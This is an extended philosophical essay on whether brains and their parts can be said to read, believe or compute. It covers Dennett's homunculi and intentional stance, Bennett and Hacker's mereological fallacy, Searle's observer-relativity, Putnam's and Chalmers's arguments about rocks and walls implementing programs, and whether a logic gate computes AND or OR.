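Dennett later changed his mind about where the series of homunculi ends. In *Brainstorms*, the neuron seemed to be the brain's equivalent of a switch. Dennett (2008) says in *Competition in the brain* that he stopped "at least one step too early". He still thinks a machine could replace a neuron, but he regrets comparing the brain to a committee with a tidy division of labour. A computer's circuits all get the electricity they need however well they perform, but he now believes that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the successful ones gain influence in their networks.

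Dennett describes a neuron as a living cell that behaves as if it had needs of its own, but he doesn't think it is conscious. If neurons are conscious, he says, "then so is athlete's foot". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he places the mindless parts inside the cell, among the proteins and tiny tubes that move things around in it.

A neuron that seeks energy doesn't restart the regress, because it isn't doing what a person does when she understands a question, and its proteins don't seek anything. But such neurons do complicate the method, as Gessell and De Brigard (2018) point out in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. A psychologist who divides memory into simpler tasks may expect to find one group of neurons that stores information and another that retrieves it. If neurons have goals of their own, the best description of what a group of them does may match neither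 task. The group might, for example, be predicting a property that isn't in the psychologist's account of memory.

Gessell and De Brigard present this as a possibility and don't identify a group of neurons for which it is true. They list findings that make neurons look less like switches: neurons can pass signals through direct links between cells, release chemicals that affect whole circuits, and apparently carry information about more than one stimulus by alternating between them. These findings show that neurons are complicated, but so are weather systems, so complexity isn't enough to show that neurons are agents. Dennett's case for agency depends more on the competition for resources, which he presents as his current belief, not an established result.

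*Desire homuncularism* goes further, proposing that a system can genuinely care about something only if its parts have simpler desires of their own. It compares a company, which still pursues profit when it replaces an employee, with a volunteer club, whose aims change with its members because those aims are made up of what the members want. By this standard, the Go-playing program AlphaGo doesn't care about winning, and language models may not care about anything either. The comparison illustrates the idea but can't show that desires must be built out of smaller ones, because the club's members are people who already have desires.

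Even if neurons have needs, those needs don't determine what their signals mean. A fibre in the frog's optic nerve may need glucose, and firing at the right moments may help it stay connected and well supplied. But it would need the same glucose whether its firing meant "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

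## The objection that only whole creatures read, know or command

Dividing an inner reader into simpler mechanisms answers the complaint that "the brain reads the signal" explains nothing. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object instead that the sentence makes no sense, because only a whole human being or animal can read, know or decide anything. A less intelligent reader would not meet this objection, since a group of neurons that reads only simple signals is still supposed to read.

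Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, distinguishes the complaint that an explanation leads to a regress from the complaint that it applies words to the wrong sort of thing. If a theorist described the whole mechanism by which the brain reads its signals, there would be no regress, but Bennett and Hacker would still object to the word "reads".

### From Wittgenstein to the "mereological fallacy"

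The objection goes back to section 281 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). An imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein means that there is no pain without pain behaviour. Wittgenstein answers that we can call something sighted or blind, conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. The critic objects that in a fairy tale even a pot can see and hear, and Wittgenstein agrees but adds that the pot can also talk.

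In "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny used this remark to criticize psychologists who describe brains as perceiving or remembering. He thought this misuse of words was closely connected with the regress.

Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, gives the example of Descartes, who warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes inside the brain looking at the images there. But Descartes then explained seeing as the soul encountering an image in the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain, so the soul still had to see the image.

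Bennett and Hacker wanted to make the charge without referring to a homunculus, or little man. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006), they recall that neuroscientists tended to dismiss the homunculus as childish and then describe the brain in psychological terms anyway. So in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) they called the mistake the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They argue that a person thinks but her brain doesn't, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, even though flying is entirely mechanical. They accuse neuroscientists of assigning to the brain the functions that Descartes assigned to an immaterial mind.

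The label "mereological fallacy" is misleading in two ways. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, admit that the mistake isn't strictly a fallacy, because a fallacy is an invalid argument and this is a misapplied word. They keep the name because the misapplied word leads people into invalid arguments. Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, adds that the mistake doesn't depend on parts and wholes. Some psychological words do apply to parts of a person, as when we say that a hand hurts, and Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers think, although a computer isn't part of an animal.

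### The argument about behaviour

Glock reconstructs the argument with three premises, which in simpler words are:

1. It makes sense to apply a psychological word to something only if that thing could meet the criteria for the word.
2. The criteria for psychological words consist of human behaviour, or behaviour that resembles it.
3. Brains and their parts cannot behave in that way.
4. So it makes no sense to apply psychological words to brains or their parts.

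Kenny explains what he means by "criteria" by contrasting them with symptoms. A red sky at night is a symptom of good weather the next day, because people had to learn from experience that the two go together. Sunshine and a cloudless sky the next day are criteria for good weather, because someone who doesn't know that they count as good weather doesn't know what "good weather" means. Likewise, singing "Adeste Fideles" from memory is a criterion for knowing the hymn.

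This isn't behaviourism, because Bennett and Hacker require only that a thing be capable of showing what we ascribe to it. Kenny points out that someone can know a hymn for years without singing it, and people can hide their pain. When Searle objected that the evidence for pain is not the pain, Bennett and Hacker agreed, but replied that their premise concerns what gives the word "pain" its meaning.

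They also argue that a scientist who finds that some pattern of brain activity accompanies pain must already have a way of telling who is in pain, and that this way can't rest on such correlations. This is a good reason to think that the scientist has to start from behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that the word "pain" can never apply where such behaviour is impossible. "Acid", for example, once meant something that tasted sour, but chemists now apply the word to substances that nobody has tasted.

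Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists can give a word a new use. We could, for example, agree to call a brain conscious whenever its owner is conscious, but they don't see what we would gain by it.

### Information, messages and maps

Bennett and Hacker deny that the brain contains information as a book does, or possesses it as a reader does. They don't object to neuroscientists measuring information in the engineer's sense, which is a matter of probabilities. Nor do they deny that an experimenter can learn things from a brain. We can work out a tree's age from its rings, but this doesn't mean that anyone encoded the age in the trunk.

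They are equally strict about codes. In their view, a code exists only if those who encode and those who are meant to decode have agreed on its conventions. Neurons have made no such agreement, so there is no neural code in this sense and no encoded message in a nerve. If a symbol is a mark with an agreed use, there are no symbols in the brain either. A physiologist can still talk about nerve signals, as long as she means pulses with causes and effects.

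Agreement is a strict condition, however. Monkeys never agreed on what a leopard alarm means, but the alarm seems to be a message. Bennett and Hacker could reply that a cry can be a message without being in code. But then the lack of an agreed code doesn't show that a nerve impulse can't be a message, and they have to rely on the argument about behaviour.

Neighbouring points in what an animal sees correspond to neighbouring points in its visual cortex. Bennett and Hacker accept this, but insist that "to discover a mapping is not to discover a map". Kenny does not object to talk of images in the brain if it means patterns that a physiologist can match with features of the scene. He objects only when a theorist supposes that the mind looks at these patterns.

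### Dennett's reply

Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, accepts Wittgenstein's remark but rejects the third premise. He thinks parts of the brain do behave like human beings, though only to some extent. According to extracts in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, he considers it an empirical discovery that they do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He agrees that ascribing full belief to them would be a mistake, so he ascribes a reduced kind, without the usual implications about comprehension and responsibility. A small child can "sort of" believe that her daddy is a doctor before she fully understands what a doctor is. He argues that part of a brain can similarly sort of believe that there is an open door ahead.

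Dennett had himself long distinguished people from their parts. *Personal and sub-personal* (Hornsby, 2000) quotes his 1969 distinction between explanations of people and explanations at the "sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Bennett and Hacker say that his distinction differs from theirs because he based it on a contrast between the mechanical and the non-mechanical. The distinction between wholes and parts applies even to a clock, which is mechanical throughout, because the whole clock keeps time and no single part does.

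They also reject the comparison with the child. She can say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she can go and look for it. Part of a brain can't do any of this, even badly. They joke that brains resemble oceans at least as much as brain processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

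Glock presents their reply with a dilemma. If "sort of believing" is still a psychological state, Dennett hasn't explained how part of a brain could be in that state. If the phrase only means that a process in the brain helps cause the person's belief, everyone can accept it, but we could do without this figure of speech. Dennett needn't be very worried by the second option, because he values such figures of speech as a way to find mechanisms that believe nothing.

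The disagreement matters more when parts of a brain seem to know different things. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain received signals only from a picture of a chicken's claw and the right half only from a picture of a snowy scene. His left hand, which the right half controls, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga's explanation was that the left half, which produces speech, didn't know about the snow and made up a reason.

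Bennett and Hacker think that such explanations merely redescribe the patient's behaviour in misleading terms. But the case is awkward for them too, because the patient's choice of the shovel is evidence that he saw the snow, while his explanation is evidence that he didn't. Gazzaniga resolves this conflict by treating the two halves of the brain separately. Bennett and Hacker can resolve it by saying that the patient could respond to the snow with his left hand but couldn't report it. Their version makes the same predictions without attributing knowledge to half a brain.

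### New meanings and literal ones

A scientist could also avoid the charge by redefining the words. Balderas Rosas reports that Bennett and Hacker let scientists apply psychological words to the brain in a derived sense, by analogy, as metaphors, or as new words that happen to sound the same. Glock adds that scientists must keep the old and new senses apart. Suppose a laboratory defines "memory" as any lasting change in the connections between neurons. A slice of brain tissue in a dish can then have a memory, but it doesn't follow that the slice remembers anything.

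In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), as Glock presents it, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that psychological words apply literally, without redefinition, to a far wider range of things than people have assumed, including neurons. She rejects the second premise because, in her view, scientific evidence can show that human behaviour was the wrong standard for deciding where these words apply.

Part of her evidence comes from mathematical models that scientists apply both to whole animals and to neurons. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the difference between the reward it expected and what it gets:

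$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V(\text{now})$ is the reward expected from the present situation, $V(\text{next})$ is the reward expected from the following one, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an animal expects four drops of juice, gets ten and expects no more afterwards, then $\delta$ is 6. If the animal corrects its expectation by a tenth of the error, it will expect 4.6 drops next time.

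Figdor thinks such models support a literal reading. Neuroscientists with a related theory use the technical term "surprisal" for a mismatch between a predicted signal in the brain and the actual one. She thinks they should call it "surprise", because an expectation has failed to match an observation.

Glock replies that this assumes neurons expect and observe things, which is the point in dispute. The models show only a formal resemblance, and planets conform to Kepler's laws without deliberately following them. If such resemblances were enough, he argues, we might have to ascribe thoughts to any physical thing. His comparison is slightly unfair, because a learning network corrects itself after an error and a planet doesn't. But the equation can describe this correction accurately whether $V$ is an expectation or just a quantity that goes up and down.

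Figdor also argues more directly that good scientific papers state truths when they apply psychological words to the brain, and that these statements can't be nonsense because nonsense can't be true. Glock answers that she assumes the statements make sense, and that even Nobel laureates can write nonsense if it is hard to spot. The experiments don't settle whether the statements make sense, because a paper can report a genuine finding in a badly chosen sentence.

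### Is a brain part of a person?

The term "mereological fallacy" implies that brains are parts of persons. Harré (2012), in *Behind the Mereological Fallacy*, argues that brains are parts of human bodies but that it isn't clear they are parts of persons. Hacker (2013), in *Before the Mereological Fallacy*, reports that Harré regards organs as tools that a person uses. Harré therefore thinks we can call the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, an organ for remembering.

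Bennett and Hacker had already answered a similar objection from Searle. They conceded that we might hesitate to call a brain part of a person, because "person" is mainly a word for moral and legal standing. But Jack's brain is part of Jack, just as his legs are. They compared this with London, which was part of the United Kingdom but, unlike the United Kingdom, was not a member of the European Union. In any case, the argument about behaviour doesn't depend on brains being parts of persons.

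Harré's suggestion about organs is more useful. Bennett and Hacker deny that we think with our brains, because we also need a brain to walk and we don't walk with it. Glock, who otherwise defends them, disagrees because the brain makes thinking possible directly but moves the legs only through nerves and muscles. And saying that we run with our legs doesn't imply that our legs go running. So a neuroscientist can say that a rat finds its way with its hippocampus without implying that the hippocampus itself finds the way.

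### Does the rat consult a map?

Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Many neuroscientists would say more than that, and one might conclude that these cells form a map that the rat consults.

The rat is a whole creature, so this sentence doesn't ascribe consulting to a part. Bennett and Hacker would still reject it, for the reasons they give when discussing the visual cortex. They say that to use a map, one must be able to read it, know its conventions and find one's way by it. A rat can find its way, but it can't read a map in its hippocampus, which it has never seen. The neuroscientist could say instead that the brain consults the map, but a brain has no eyes and doesn't go anywhere.

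Dennett defended talk of maps in the visual cortex partly because the activity there has the geometry of an image. That defence doesn't work for the hippocampus, where neighbouring cells often fire in widely separated places. But the neuroscientist could define a map as a set of cells in which two cells tend to fire together more the closer the places where they fire. Experiments can then show whether the hippocampus contains one. To justify the word "consults", Dennett would also look for a mechanism that uses the cells' activity to steer the rat.

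Suppose there is such a mechanism. An experimenter stimulates the cells for the east end of a track while the rat is at the west end, and the rat sets off in the wrong direction for its food. Dennett can say that the map misled the rat, while Bennett and Hacker can say that the stimulation made the rat mistake where it was. This description is consistent with their view, because the rat's behaviour shows the mistake.

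Suppose the rat smells the food and goes the right way despite the stimulation. The rat hasn't made a mistake. Dennett could still say that part of its brain sort of believed it was at the east end, and that the smell overruled this belief. Bennett and Hacker would say there was only an unusual burst of firing, which didn't affect where the rat went. The rat's behaviour can't show whether the burst was an error. These cells usually fire at the east end, but that isn't enough to make the burst an error, because a correlation by itself can't be mistaken.

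## Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative meaning

John Searle would say that the burst of firing in the rat's hippocampus means nothing, and so can't be wrong, unless somebody treats it as a sign of something. He makes an exception for conscious thoughts and experiences, which he thinks are about things whether or not anyone interprets them.

### Hearts, chairs and computers

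A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone knows about it, and leaves carried out photosynthesis long before there were botanists. Searle calls such features intrinsic. Being a chair is observer-relative, because it depends on somebody using or regarding a thing as a chair. We might find a boulder of exactly the right shape to sit on, but it couldn't have functioned as a chair before anyone was there to use it. (Elsewhere he says that even the heart's function, as opposed to what the heart does, is observer-relative.)

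The term "observer-relative" is a little misleading because, as Preston points out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, observation has little to do with it. A chair that nobody ever sits on is still a chair, because somebody designed it as one. Whether a piece of paper is money also has a correct answer, although that answer depends on what a central bank once decided. Searle later denied that "observer-dependent" means arbitrary, since we can't use just any piece of circuitry as a logic gate.

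In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argues that being a computer is observer-relative, like being a chair, and not intrinsic, like being a heart. He gives two arguments, one about a wall and one about symbols. Both differ from his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. There, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that this is enough for understanding.

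### The wall that runs a word processor

Engineers could build a computer out of almost anything. Searle cites Ned Block's logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn's pigeons that compute by pecking. He remarks that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, while a computer only needs states that someone could label 0 and 1.

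But then almost anything would seem to be a computer. Searle claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is also running every other program, including any that runs in a brain.

Hilary Putnam had already offered a proof of a similar claim in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through the proof step by step. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. If it spends one minute in each state from 12:00 to 12:07, it goes through the sequence ABABABA.

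Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly. Let $s_1$ stand for all the conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ for those of the second minute, and so on.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
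| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Putnam defines a physical state *a* as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and a state *b* as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$. The rock then goes through *abababa*, which matches the automaton at every step. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input and any object that never repeats itself. So if having a mind only requires running the right program, rocks have minds. The philosopher Oron Shagrir adds, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, that a human brain would also run infinitely many programs at once, each with a different mind.

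This argument depends mainly on the word "or", which also turned the frog's mistakes about flies into correct reports of "a fly or a seed". Chalmers knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out *a* and *b*, so he doesn't rely on the objection that they are unnatural.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. To implement an automaton in which state *b* follows state *a*, an object must go into *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a condition that counts as neither state. An automaton can also have states that don't come up on a particular run. If its rule is that D follows C, then the object *would* have to go into D if it were in C, and Putnam has said nothing about what the rock would do. Chalmers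 compares the rock to a video of his life, which goes through the right sequence of states but can't respond to anything new.

Chalmers then shows that this objection isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for the sequence that the automaton actually goes through. With the dial at 2, they can stand for the sequence that starts from a state the automaton hasn't reached, and further settings can cover any states that remain. The object's states then match the automaton's, and would have matched them from any other starting point. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes only that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

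An automaton that takes input is harder to match, because its next state depends on both its present state and its input. But an object that records all its inputs can still match it without doing the same computation. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it is given, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it counts as an implementation of the second.

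Chalmers therefore requires states with parts, just as the state of a chessboard consists of what is on each square. Each part of the automaton's state must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require, even for combinations of states that never occur. An object could still meet these requirements trivially if every region kept a record of all the others. But with three regions, each record would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. No actual wall is like this, but Chalmers admits that such an object is logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

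Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreats to the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. This might matter for consciousness. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who doubts that blocking a connection a system isn't using at the time could change its experience. If it couldn't, it is hard to see how experience could depend on what the system would have done in other circumstances. But this is an objection to the theory that running a program is enough for consciousness. It doesn't show that the wall is running WordStar, because a system that would ignore every key you pressed isn't a word processor.

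Searle had already conceded most of this. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall by taking account of causal relations and of whether anyone can program and control the system. In a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), quoted in White's *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, he asked for a causal structure that supports claims about what would have happened under other conditions. He didn't think a stricter definition would help his opponents, though, because his argument about symbols doesn't depend on the wall.

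### Does a symbol need someone to use it?

Searle argues that being a symbol is not a physical feature of anything, because the same letter can be written in ink or in chalk, which may have no chemistry in common, and no voltmeter can detect that a voltage represents a 1. If computing is the manipulation of symbols, then nothing computes until somebody treats some of its states as symbols. He therefore says that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than that it is false, and compares it with asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book.

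An opponent could define computing without zeros and ones, as going through distinct states in the right causal order. Searle replies that a physical state has a computational role only if someone assigns it one. This is his real disagreement with Chalmers, who thinks causal relations are enough to give a state its role. On Chalmers's account, an observer can choose among several true descriptions of what a system computes, but can't make a false one true.

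Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" for the word "intrinsic". Searle sometimes calls a feature intrinsic if the lower-level physical facts settle whether a thing has it, and sometimes if we can define the feature in physical terms. Most often he just means that the feature is real, as opposed to "as if".

These meanings differ even in Searle's own example. "Pump" may be as hard to define in the language of physics as "clock", but the physical facts about a heart settle that it pumps, and the pumping is real. So even if nobody can define "symbol" in physical terms, it doesn't follow that symbols exist only relative to an observer. Searle needs to show that the physical facts leave open whether a state is a symbol.

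Searle's conclusion also doesn't follow from the fact that one object can run many programs. White argues that a feature can depend on a choice of description without depending on an observer. Physicists choose to describe an ice cube by its temperature instead of by the position of each molecule, but their knowledge and choices don't make it melt.

Preston nevertheless thinks Searle is right that designers had to pair one kind of voltage with 0 and another with 1 before an electronic device could be a computer, and that nothing in the electronics made one pairing better than the other. Preston doubts that anything in physics, chemistry or biology is like this. White's discussion of DNA suggests a possible exception. Nothing about a particular group of three bases requires it to go with one amino acid rather than another. No designer chose the pairing, but once it had come about, there were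 good biological reasons for it to last.

### Who is reading the description?

The argument about symbols is also Searle's answer to Dennett's way of getting rid of homunculi. In the machine that multiplies six by eight, the stupidest homunculi deal only in zeros and ones, but somebody outside the machine still has to treat its voltages as zeros and ones. Searle adds that his opponents already admit that the multiplication is observer-relative, so they should admit the same about the digits. Endicott replies that most of them don't admit this. They think the multiplication is as real as the digits, and that what happens at the lower level determines what happens at the higher one. Endicott is probably right about what they think, but this doesn't explain what made the voltages into digits.

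David Marr's *Vision* (1982), the most influential computational theory of sight, proposed that the visual system starts from the flat pattern of light on the retina and works out a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asks, "Who is reading the description?"

Marr's defenders could say that nobody reads the state he calls a description. It helps steer a hand towards a cup, and the mechanisms that move the hand respond to it without understanding it. That would remove the need for a homunculus. But a state can help steer a hand without describing anything, so they would still need to justify calling it a description.

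Searle would rather explain vision without computational terms. He points out that Lettvin and colleagues explained the responses of the frog's optic fibres entirely by anatomy and physiology, and that nobody complained that they had described only the hardware and missed the program. In his view, asking how the visual system computes the distance of an object is like asking how a nail computes how far to go into a board. Chalmers could accept part of the comparison, since he thinks every physical system implements some trivial computation. But he thinks the brain differs from the nail because its parts interact in far more complex ways.

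Searle also argues that symbols don't cause anything, because only physical states do. He grants that we can explain how a computer responds to a keypress by saying that it is running the text editor vi and not emacs. But he compares this to saying that a novel begins with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. In both cases, he says, we are referring to what the programmer or author intended.

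The comparison with a printed page seems wrong, because the next sentence on a page doesn't change according to what the reader does. If we know that a machine is running the text editor vi, we also know what would have happened if the user had pressed a different key, and this would still be true if everyone forgot who wrote the program.

Searle argues that the brain does not process information. Someone who uses a computer encodes information in its voltages and later interprets the output. But when Searle sees a car coming towards him, the light sets off chemical reactions in his eyes and brain, which result in a visual experience rather than a sentence about a car for someone to interpret. This argument is convincing if information requires someone to encode it and someone to read it, but not for natural information, which requires neither.

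### AND or OR?

Like the gates in the multiplying machine, a device with two input wires and one output wire can compute AND or OR, depending on which voltage we count as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 (AND) | If high is 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
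| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call computation indeterminate when one system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which it is actually computing. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that a system's physical workings usually don't determine which function it computes, and they warn neuroscientists to be careful about saying that a neural system computes a particular function. A single neural structure may serve several cognitive purposes by computing different functions.

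The gate differs from the wall because its physics limits which readings an observer can choose. There are sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Even if we choose the labels separately for each of the three wires, we can get only eight of these functions from this device, and "exactly one of the two" isn't among them.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir asks what happens when a gate controls something. Suppose it controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. (His gate is the mirror image of the one in the table, but the example works the same way.) If each sensor sends a high voltage when pressed, and a high output moves the arm, then the arm moves only when both sides are pressed, so AND seems to explain the movement. If the sensors instead send a low voltage when pressed, and a low output moves the arm,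 then pressure on either side moves it, so OR seems to explain the movement.

Since the gate is the same in both cases, Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate must determine what it computes. He thinks content does this, because a high voltage represents pressure in one arm and a low voltage represents pressure in the other. If he is right, we can't say what a system computes until we know what its states represent, so their content can't come from computation.

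The philosopher Frances Egan rejects this in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. The arms behave differently because different voltages reach the gate, which is an ordinary causal fact. We can call the voltages representations of pressure, but this adds nothing to the explanation.

Egan is right that the wiring explains every movement, but it doesn't determine whether the robot computes AND or OR. The arm moves only when there is pressure on the left *and* on the right, so it stays still when pressure is absent on the left *or* on the right. The whole robot therefore computes AND if we take pressure and movement as 1, and OR if we take their absence as 1. An engineer who wants the arm to grip will prefer the first description, but one who wants it to stay still without a firm hold may prefer the second.

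Perhaps the question has no answer and doesn't need one. Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, holds that a system can compute without representing anything. Shagrir reports that Piccinini is among those who deny that the labels belong to a theory of computation. On such a view, the table describes a single computation under two names. This is a reasonable way to treat the gate, but the description "AND gate" is then partly about the device and partly about our labels. Curtis-Trudel accepts this relativity in *The Determinacy of Computation* and argues that a system has a unique computational identity once we fix a scheme of labels. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, is closer to Searle and treats computational descriptions as interpretations that we adopt for our purposes.

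What a circuit computes can depend on how we group its voltages as well as how we label them. Suppose a circuit uses low, medium and high voltages. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other combination gives a medium output. If we count medium voltages as low, the circuit computes AND. If we count them as high, it computes OR, even though high means 1 in both cases.

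In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini try to exclude arbitrary groupings like Putnam's by requiring physical states to carry exactly as much information about the course of a computation as the computational states matched with them. This rule seems to exclude the rock, because the rock's exact condition reveals which minute of the run it is in and the label A doesn't. It also seems to favour describing the circuit as having three values, because both of the other descriptions omit a difference that affects the output. But it doesn't determine which voltage should count as 1 in the original gate, since swapping the labels loses no information.

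### What makes a conscious experience about something?

Searle avoids a regress of observers because he thinks our thoughts have content intrinsically. He holds that specific biological processes in the brain cause our conscious experiences, and that a visual experience of a car is as real and concrete as a hurricane or the digestion of a meal.

Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers hardly begins to explain content. We can ask him a version of his own question about computers: what facts about the neurons make this an experience of a car, and not of a growing patch of colour? Digestion is a poor model because it can go wrong but can't be false. Biologists have also explained digestion by describing how acids and enzymes break food down. Searle doesn't describe how any process in the brain produces an experience *of* something, so his appeal to causal powers explains little more than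 Molière's doctor did when he said that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-producing power.

Searle could reply that he never promised such a theory. We know that we see cars, and by Dennett's own standards it is respectable to assume an ability before explaining it, as geneticists did, while biologists look for the mechanism. But Searle also makes the explanation harder to find, because he insists that a pattern of causes a computer could share with the brain would be too abstract to explain a visual experience. He doesn't say what biologists should look for instead.

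Appealing to consciousness may reintroduce an interpreter. As Endicott notes, Searle treats "consciousness" and "awareness" as near synonyms, and being aware of something is arguably a way of interpreting it. If so, the conscious person is an interpreter whose ability to interpret still needs explaining. If "consciousness" refers only to how an experience feels, it doesn't obviously have to be about anything, and Endicott sees no reason why symbols in the brain couldn't come with a feeling too.

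For Searle, the spikes in the frog's optic nerve are not about bugs, although they may help to cause a visual experience. Suppose the frog does have such an experience when it snaps at a drifting seed. Searle has moved the question of content from the nerve to the experience, but we cannot tell from his account of the brain whether the experience is of a fly or only of a small dark moving thing.

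## The intentional stance and whether it needs someone to take it

Dennett thinks the answer depends on how well we can predict what the whole frog does by treating it as a hunter of flies, an approach he calls the intentional stance. He would not look for the answer in the frog's experience, because he thinks that neither a nerve nor an experience is about anything on its own.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

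In his 1971 paper, Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do.

To predict a chess computer's next move from the physical stance, you work it out using the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but the calculation would be far too long to carry out. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a machine won't respond because it's full of flood water.

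From the design stance, you predict what the machine will do from its program, assuming that every part works as designed. If you know that the program looks only three moves ahead and favors moves that win pieces, you can predict that it will take a pawn even if this loses its queen on the fourth move. You don't need to know what the machine is made of, but your prediction will fail if a part breaks.

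From the intentional stance, you assume that the chess computer works and is well designed. You credit it with goals, such as checkmate, and with information, such as where the pieces are and perhaps your weakness for swapping knights for bishops. Then you work out which move would be rational. This method fails if the design is poor; for example, you would wrongly expect the pawn-grabbing program to protect its queen. The method also gives no clear answer if several moves are equally good or if the computer is better at chess than you are.

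We have to work out beliefs and desires together. If a man stands under a tree, we can conclude he believes it's raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. Dennett starts with what a creature needs. If we found living things on another planet, we could identify what feeds and threatens them, and assume that natural selection had given them mostly suitable responses. We could then credit them with mostly true beliefs about their surroundings. Individual beliefs could be false, but Dennett thinks it makes no sense to describe a system as having mostly false beliefs.

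Dennett also wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to predict it, and that the decision to adopt the stance is pragmatic. That makes content sound like a mere convenience. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of a view he thought philosophers were converging on, which is that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, but we can't do without talking about them.

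### What the Martians would miss

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described two opposing views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus, while on the second it is more like whether she has style or talent. Dennett wanted to combine the first view's objectivity with the second's reliance on interpretation.

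Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces part of Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about Martians who can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones, an index of American share prices, by tracking subatomic particles. They do this without treating anyone as believing or wanting anything. If talk of beliefs is only a shortcut for those who can't do the physics, then we are believers only to creatures as limited as ourselves.

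Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose a broker telephones an order for 500 General Motors shares. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have used different words, or asked a colleague to call, and the market would have reacted the same way. Each of these alternatives is an order for 500 shares, and that description isn't in terms of particles. A Martian could still predict every event by calculating the effect of each alternative separately, so he would miss only the generalisation that covers them all.

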